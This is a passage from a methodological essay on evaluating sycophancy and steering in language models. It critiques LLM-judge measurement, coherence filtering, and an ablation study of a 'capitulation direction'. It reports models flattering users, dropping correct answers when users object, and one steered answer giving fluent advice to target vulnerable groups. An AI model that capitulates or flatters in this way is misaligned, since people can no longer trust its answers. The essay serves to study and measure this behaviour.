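| All capitals | 97.8 | 0.0 | 91.1 | 97.0 |
| Optimism | 88.7 | 78.5 | 98.0 | 98.3 |

In all seven cases, the model that showed more of the trait also had lower coherence. With preventative steering, this was true in five of seven cases, all except evil and hallucination. Learning the trait may really have made the writing slightly worse. But the rubric also covers whether an answer suits its context, and a judge could easily mark down a well-written Spanish reply to an English question on that basis. A strict filter would then remove replies for being in Spanish, mostly from the undefended model, and make the defence look weaker than it was.

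Filtering out answers with low coherence scores could also distort a comparison of two defences. Grant and colleagues print three answers from the model trained with preventative steering to a question about handling conflicts between groups. Their evil scores are 0, 44 and 90, and their coherence scores are 93, 83 and 65. The last answer is fluent advice to target the most vulnerable group first. A coherence threshold of 70 would remove that answer and keep the two milder ones. The inoculated model's most evil answer to the same question also scored 90 for evil, but it would stay because its coherence score was 89. If this happened often, filtering would make preventative steering look better than inoculation prompting. The researchers chose these answers to show the range of scores, so the examples aren't evidence of how often this happens.

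One way to look for this bias is to compare the trait scores of removed and kept answers within each arm. If the removed answers score much higher, someone should read them before discarding them.

### Bounds for the missing outputs

In the invented example, 20 of the 100 steered outputs were incoherent, and the blind judge had marked them all as not sycophantic. Removing them leaves 42 sycophantic outputs out of 80, or 52.5%, which reduces the drop from the baseline from 18 points to 7.5.

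The filtered rate is a fair estimate only if the 20 broken outputs would have been sycophantic about as often as the rest, had the model written them properly. The true rate across all 100 outputs could be anywhere from 42%, if none of the broken ones would have been sycophantic, to 62%, if all of them would have been. Compared with the baseline of 60%, steering could therefore have lowered the rate by as much as 18 points or raised it by as much as 2.

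In general, if the filter removes $m$ of $n$ outputs and $k$ of the remaining ones show the behaviour, then

$$\frac{k}{n} \;\le\; \text{true rate} \;\le\; \frac{k+m}{n}$$

This range is $m/n$ wide, which is the share of outputs removed. A larger sample doesn't narrow it, because steering would make about the same share of the new outputs incoherent. The bounds assume that the judge was right about the coherent outputs, and they leave out sampling error, which a team would have to add.

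If both conditions used the same 100 prompts, the team can learn more by checking the baseline answers to the 20 prompts where the steered model became incoherent. Suppose 18 of those answers were sycophantic. The baseline then has 42 sycophantic answers on the other 80 prompts, the same number as the steered model. Steering made no difference to the rate on those 80 prompts, and the 7.5-point fall after filtering came entirely from removing prompts that tended to produce flattery. If only 12 of the 20 had been sycophantic, the baseline rate on the other 80 would still be 60%, and the 7.5-point fall would remain. The filtered comparison should therefore use the same prompts in both conditions, although it still can't show what the steered model would have written on the excluded prompts if it had stayed coherent.

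A team in this position should report the filtered rate along with the share removed and the bounds:

| | Baseline | Steered |
|---|---|---|
| Sycophantic among coherent outputs | 60 of 100 (60%) | 42 of 80 (52.5%) |
| Share removed as broken | 0% | 20% |
| Bounds on the true rate | 60% | 42% to 62% |

If the baseline also has broken outputs, its rate is a range too. The lowest possible effect is the steered model's lower bound minus the baseline's upper bound, and the highest is the steered model's upper bound minus the baseline's lower bound.

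The bounds are narrower when fewer outputs are broken. A threshold of 50 on GPT-4.1-mini's coherence scores would remove 3.83% of the answers in Grant and colleagues' evil arms. If an arm loses a typical share, the bounds on its average are about 4 points apart on a 100-point scale. That uncertainty is too small to account for a 60-point effect, but too large to settle which of two defences scoring 33.3 and 31.6 is better.

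If the team only wants to know how often users of the steered model would see flattery, it can use the 42% figure without the bounds, because broken outputs contain no flattery. The bounds matter when the team claims that steering made the model more candid. If the bounds are too wide to support that claim, the team can try weaker steering that breaks fewer outputs.

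## A sycophancy study tested against all three controls

Capitulation is a form of sycophancy in which a model gives up a correct answer because the user objects. Aamir and Bin Adil (2026), in *A Capitulation Direction Emerges With Scale and Is Causally Load-Bearing*, looked for a direction responsible for it in eight Qwen and Llama models. When they ablated the direction in Qwen2.5-7B, the model reversed fewer of its correct answers. They fixed their hypotheses before collecting data and tested several of their measurement choices. But an LLM judge decided what counted as a reversal, so the result needs the same checks as any other judged effect.

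### The two-turn task and its four verdicts

Each episode starts with a trivia question from a pool of 568. The model answers, the user objects, and the model replies again. The objection is simple ("Are you certain about that?"), authoritative (an expert disagrees), emotional (the user is upset) or social (other people disagree), and each type has five wordings. The study's predecessor, *No Usable Linear "Capitulation Direction" in Two Small LLMs* (2026), used only one wording per type. In that paper, emotional objections made Llama-3.2-1B reverse its answer more often than simple ones did, with an odds ratio of 4.0. With five wordings, the ratio was 0.86 and the difference was no longer significant.

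The judge, Claude Haiku 4.5, labels each second reply by its final answer as CORRECT, INCORRECT, RETRACTED (no final answer) or UNCLEAR. If the first answer was correct, INCORRECT counts as a flip and CORRECT as a hold. RETRACTED and UNCLEAR count as abandonment. The main outcome is the flip rate.

### How a direction passes validation

Aamir and Bin Adil recorded the model's activations just before its second reply. For each question that had produced both flips and holds, they subtracted the average activation for the holds from the average for the flips, then averaged these differences over questions to get a single direction. Comparing episodes of the same question keeps the direction from simply separating easy questions from hard ones.

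A direction passes validation if its AUROC for predicting flips on questions left out of the fit is at least 0.70 and exceeds a permutation threshold. The researchers set this threshold by shuffling the flip and hold labels within each question 20 times, rerunning the analysis after each shuffle, and taking the mean AUROC plus two standard deviations.

Testing on held-out questions is essential because activations have so many dimensions that some direction will separate almost any small set of examples. In the earlier paper, a direction fitted to 13 questions had an AUROC of 0.81 on those questions but only 0.53 on held-out ones.

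All three models with at least 7 billion parameters passed, and the five smaller ones failed. The same procedure also looked for a direction that separates prompts with an objection from prompts without one. It scored 1.000 in every model, so the procedure can find directions even in the models that failed.

### What the ablation changed

The researchers then removed the direction at every layer while the model answered questions they hadn't used to fit the direction. The ablation also affected the model's first answers, so they compared the arms only on questions that the model had initially answered correctly in both.

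| Model | AUROC | Permutation threshold | Questions | Flip rate without ablation | Change with ablation (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 0.632 (fails) | 0.580 | 97 | 24.0% | −2.1 points (−5.9 to +2.1) |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.778 (passes) | 0.574 | 150 | 17.8% | −4.8 points (−8.3 to −1.2) |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.710 (passes) | 0.602 | 177 | 21.2% | +1.4 points (−2.0 to +4.8) |

The Qwen2.5-7B result covers 600 episodes, with four objections per question, so the number of flips fell from about 107 to about 78. The interval is far enough from zero that the result remains significant after correcting for testing three models.

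Qwen2.5-1.5B, where the direction had failed validation, served as a negative control. If ablating that direction also reduced flips, the ablation might just be disturbing the model generally. Aamir and Bin Adil say that ablation "moves nothing" in this model, but the interval includes a fall of 4.8 points. The effects in the two Qwen models differ by 2.7 points, with a standard error of about 2.7. The comparison looks slightly stronger in relative terms, because flips fell by 27% in Qwen2.5-7B and the same relative fall in the smaller model would be 6.5 points, just outside its interval. Even a clear null result in Qwen2.5-1.5B wouldn't show what ablating some other direction does to Qwen2.5-7B.

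The Llama interval does exclude a fall of 4.8 points. Aamir and Bin Adil conclude that a direction's effect depends on the margin by which it passes validation, not on whether it beats the permutation threshold. This is plausible, but it is based on three models that also differ in size and family. A fourth model, Qwen2.5-14B, passed with an AUROC of 0.720. The study plan also required an ablation on this model, but the researchers postponed it to stay within their budget.

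### Which way the judge errs

One of the authors relabelled 200 second replies without seeing the judge's verdicts. Half came from Qwen2.5-1.5B and half from Llama-3.2-1B.

| Author's label | Judge: correct | Judge: incorrect | Judge: retracted | Judge: unclear | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 70 | 14 | 1 | 7 | 92 |
| Incorrect | 6 | 63 | 2 | 2 | 73 |
| Retracted | 2 | 2 | 26 | 0 | 30 |
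| Unclear | 1 | 1 | 0 | 3 | 5 |

They agreed on 162 of the 200 replies (81%), with a Cohen's kappa of 0.707, just above the study plan's minimum of 0.70. Sampling error alone gives this kappa a 95% interval of roughly 0.62 to 0.79, which includes values below the minimum.

The judge was more likely to reject a correct answer than to accept a wrong one. It marked 14 replies as incorrect that the author considered correct, and 6 as correct that the author considered incorrect. Aamir and Bin Adil therefore describe their flip rates as upper bounds. That is reasonable for the rates, but the measured difference between two arms can still be smaller than the true difference. If the judge is equally accurate in both arms, Schultzberg's formula from earlier puts the measured difference at about 0.73 times the true one for these labels, so a measured fall of 4.8 points would correspond to a true fall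 of about 6.6.

The danger is that the judge's accuracy differs between the arms. In this sample, the judge marked as incorrect 17 (13%) of the 127 replies that the author had not labelled incorrect. The measured flip rate in the ablated Qwen2.5-7B was also 13%. If the judge made this mistake as often with Qwen2.5-7B as with the two small models, its errors alone could account for every flip it found in the ablated arm. The judge may well be more accurate on the larger model's replies, but the sample included none of them.

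A modest difference in this error rate between the arms could produce the main result. If the judge wrongly marked 13% of non-flips as flips in the unmodified arm and 7% in the ablated arm, the measured flip rate would fall by about 5 points with no change in behaviour. This could happen if the ablated model apologised less before repeating its correct answer, which would make its replies easier to classify. Having someone label a few hundred Qwen2.5-7B replies from each arm, without knowing which arm they came from, would help show whether the error rates differ.

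The program that reads the verdicts can fail too. During work on the earlier paper, the first judged run gave a model with 1.5 billion parameters an initial accuracy of 100%. The program searched each verdict for the word CORRECT, which is also part of INCORRECT, so it counted every wrong answer as right. The researchers noticed only because the result was impossible, and a bug that misread a tenth of the verdicts would have been much harder to spot.

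### Numerical precision changes one label in ten

Aamir and Bin Adil ran the same model with 32-bit numbers and with two 16-bit formats, bfloat16 and float16. The judge's labels matched those from the 32-bit run for only 88.4% of episodes with bfloat16 and 89.6% with float16. The model always chose its most likely next token, so random sampling didn't cause the disagreements.

When two possible next tokens are almost equally likely, a tiny rounding difference can change which one the model picks, and everything it writes afterwards may then be different. Du, Khan and colleagues (2026), in *Greedy Decoding Is Not Precision-Invariant*, found that switching between the two 16-bit formats changed 49% to 100% of outputs, depending on the model and benchmark. With Qwen2.5-3B, 19% of the mathematics problems in one benchmark went from right to wrong or the reverse. *Understanding and Mitigating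 Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) reports that, at low precision, outputs can also change with the GPU type, number of GPUs and batch size, and recommends 32-bit numbers for reproducibility.

Label changes of this kind mostly add noise if they go equally often in each direction. If 10% of the labels in 600 episodes changed, the net shift from those 60 changes would typically be about 8 episodes, or 1.3 percentage points. The shift could be systematic if one arm ran at a different precision or in different software. Aamir and Bin Adil avoided this by running both arms with 32-bit numbers in the same software, after finding that their two programs for running models often produced different replies.

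### Withdrawn answers can reverse a comparison

In Qwen2.5-1.5B, 37 questions produced a flip after the simple objection but not after the emotional one, and 15 did the reverse, so simple objections caused more flips (odds ratio 0.41). When the researchers counted abandonment as a flip, the odds ratio became 1.47, with more flips after emotional objections. This reversed result was not significant (p = 0.079), but a paper that reported only the combined count would have missed a clear finding and suggested the opposite.

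Many replies labelled RETRACTED didn't withdraw an answer. For example, when one social objection claimed that the model's friends disagreed, models explained that they had no friends. A second round of grading classified 50% to 99% of the RETRACTED replies, depending on the model, as responses to the objection's premise. Such responses were common after wordings that didn't ask the model to reconsider. Three of these wordings led to abandonment in 25% to 30% of episodes, compared with 0.9% for the original wording.

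Counting abandonment together with flips changes the ablation result for Qwen2.5-7B only slightly. Abandonment fell from 2.0% to 1.5%, so the combined rate fell by about 5.3 points, compared with 4.8 for flips alone.

### Equal numbers of repetition loops

To ablate a direction, the researchers had to use software that can alter activations while the model runs. With this software, Llama-3.1-8B got stuck in repetition loops in 94 episodes (13.3%) in each arm. With the faster software they used for their other tests, the same weights produced loops in under 1% of episodes.

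Equal numbers of loops rule out the possibility that the ablated arm had fewer flips only because more of its replies were broken. But the loops could still have affected different episodes in each arm, or removed a different mix of flips and holds. Similarly, equal dropout from each arm of a clinical trial can still bias the result, as Bell, Kenward and colleagues (2013) explain in *Differential dropout and bias in randomised controlled trials*.

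For example, suppose the judge counted none of the loops as flips, but without looping, 40 of the 94 looping replies in the unmodified arm and only 10 of the 94 in the ablated arm would have been flips. The ablation would then have lowered the flip rate by 2.8 points, although the measured rate rose by 1.4. These numbers are invented and rather extreme, but the equal totals don't rule them out.

Aamir and Bin Adil also recalculated the Llama effect without the abandoned replies and got +0.4 points. This removes only the loops that the judge marked RETRACTED or UNCLEAR, so a reply that names an answer and then loops could still count as a hold or a flip. Comparing only the episodes in which neither arm looped would be more informative, though such filtering can introduce bias. Even then, the result would apply to a version of Llama that breaks down far more often than the one in the study's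 other experiments.

The paper reports no such problem for Qwen2.5-7B, citing the low abandonment rates in both arms. A direct count of loops would be better evidence, for the same reason.

### What the judge could see

The paper describes the judge's rubric but doesn't print the prompt, so readers can't tell from the paper whether the prompt revealed which arm a transcript came from. The study's transcripts and verdicts are public, so blind re-scoring would be quick. Qwen2.5-7B would need about 1,200 judgments, and the earlier paper reports that roughly 1,000 take minutes. If the original prompt didn't reveal the arm, re-scoring with the same prompt would only measure the judge's consistency.

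The judge would still need the question, the accepted answers and the model's first reply, because it can't interpret a second reply of "Yes, I'm certain" without the first. Whether it should see the user's objection depends on the comparison. Both arms of the ablation received the same objections, so seeing them can't reveal the arm. But when the researchers compare emotional objections with simple ones, the objection is the condition, and a judge might read the same reply differently after each. The judge and the author disagreed on 30.6% of replies to simple objections and 15.4% of replies to emotional ones, though differences between the four types of objection could be due to chance (p = 0.091).

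Scoring the responses with another judge could show whether the result depends on Claude Haiku 4.5. *Gotta Catch them all* (2026), another study of sycophancy, re-scored all 5,000 of its responses with a second judge. The two judges' scores correlated at 0.95, but their averages for one condition were 0.046 and 0.146. As in Grant and colleagues' study, the judges agreed more closely on the order than on the scores.

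### What an answer match would add

Trivia questions have known answers, so this study suits a judge-free measure. Searching the second reply for the correct answer can miss capitulations, because a model may mention that answer while rejecting it. For example, "You're right, it's not Mars, it's Venus" contains "Mars", so the search would count it as a hold. In the earlier paper, this method gave capitulation rates 18 and 24 points lower than the judge's for the two models.

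A better method is to ask the model to put its final answer on a separate line in a fixed format, and to compare only that line with the accepted answers. *Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy* (Huang and Zhang, 2026) did this for moral judgements, where each free-text reply ended with a line naming the verdict. Using this method on both arms of the ablation would test whether flips really fell or whether the judge had reacted to the tone of the replies.

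However, the extra instruction could change the behaviour. *Are You Sure You're Sure?* (2026) found that the position of a formatting instruction affected how often models gave in. Huang and Zhang compared free replies with yes-or-no questions and forced choices. For objections that don't propose another answer, the kind Aamir and Bin Adil used, model rankings from different formats correlated at only 0.30 to 0.63. A team should therefore put the instruction in the same place in both arms and judge the free text as well.

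Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026) show how the two kinds of measure can disagree in *Don't Blame The Preferences*. They steered three models towards and away from sycophancy, and measured how likely each model was to choose whichever of two options, A or B, matched the user's opinion. They ignored any setting where the total probability of A and B fell below half its normal value. A judge also scored the models' free-text replies to 20 other prompts on a scale from 0 to 100.

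| Model | Measure | Steered away | Unsteered | Steered towards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SmolLM3 3B | Probability of sycophantic choice | 56% | 83% | 84% |
| SmolLM3 3B | Judged sycophancy | 16.8 | 23.0 | 49.5 |
| OLMo 3 7B | Probability of sycophantic choice | 65% | 80% | 78% |
| OLMo 3 7B | Judged sycophancy | 16.2 | 27.2 | 28.0 |
| Tülu 3 8B | Probability of sycophantic choice | 60% | 79% | 81% |
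| Tülu 3 8B | Judged sycophancy | 16.2 | 21.5 | 41.8 |

The judge scores come from the strongest steering in each direction. The probabilities, which I calculated from the log-odds changes in the paper, come from whichever accepted strength worked best. In SmolLM3 and Tülu, steering towards sycophancy roughly doubled the judge's score but hardly changed the choices.

The choice questions are part of the explanation. Strong steering made the models favour "Agree", even though "Disagree" was the sycophantic choice on 100 of the 300 items, so the judge-free measure had its own bias. Scoring trivia by matching answers would avoid this bias, because the correct answer isn't always the same word.

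### What a KL check would add

Aamir and Bin Adil report no KL divergence or perplexity, no test on neutral prompts, and no random or unrelated control direction in Qwen2.5-7B. If the KL divergence on neutral prompts stayed within a limit based on harmless changes, general damage to the model would be a less likely explanation for the fall in flips.

Yang and colleagues used a related check that doesn't depend on the judge. They measured the steered replies' perplexity, or how improbable the replies were under the unsteered model. At the strongest settings, it was typically 1.1 to 1.3 times that of the normal replies, so the doubled sycophancy scores are unlikely to come from garbled text.

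The ablation paper reports how many questions both arms answered correctly at first, but not how many only the unmodified model got right. If the ablation made Qwen2.5-7B forget many answers, that would be a sign of damage, but the comparison of flips leaves those questions out.

Ablating a control direction in Qwen2.5-7B would address the doubt left by the smaller model's negative control. The researchers could fit directions to the same episodes with shuffled labels, as they already do to set the permutation threshold, and ablate those. Ablation has no adjustable strength, so they would have to choose directions whose removal causes a similar KL divergence on neutral prompts.

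None of this would rule out an ablation that makes the model take less account of objections. A model that ignored every objection would never flip, and it could still write normal recipes. There is some reason to suspect this, because each question had only one episode per type of objection. The researchers therefore always compared a flip with a hold that had followed a different type, and the resulting direction could partly encode the objection's wording. When they later fitted a separate direction for each type, the directions all pointed broadly the same way, which suggests that wording isn't the whole explanation. But in Qwen2.5-7B, the cosine between two of them was as low as 0.10.

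The episodes that start with a wrong answer could test this. Without ablation, Qwen2.5-7B corrected itself after an objection in 19.4% of them. That rate should stay about the same if the ablation specifically reduces capitulation, but fall along with the flip rate if it makes the model ignore objections in general. The paper reports the ablation only for questions that both arms initially got right. The test would also need more questions, because a relative fall of 27%, from 19.4% to about 14%, would be hard to detect with only 120 to 224 such episodes per model.

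As a complementary control, Huang and Zhang replay each conversation with the objection deleted and ask for the answer again. Some models change their answers even without the objection. Running this replay with and without the ablation would show whether the ablation reduces answer changes in general or only those that follow an objection.
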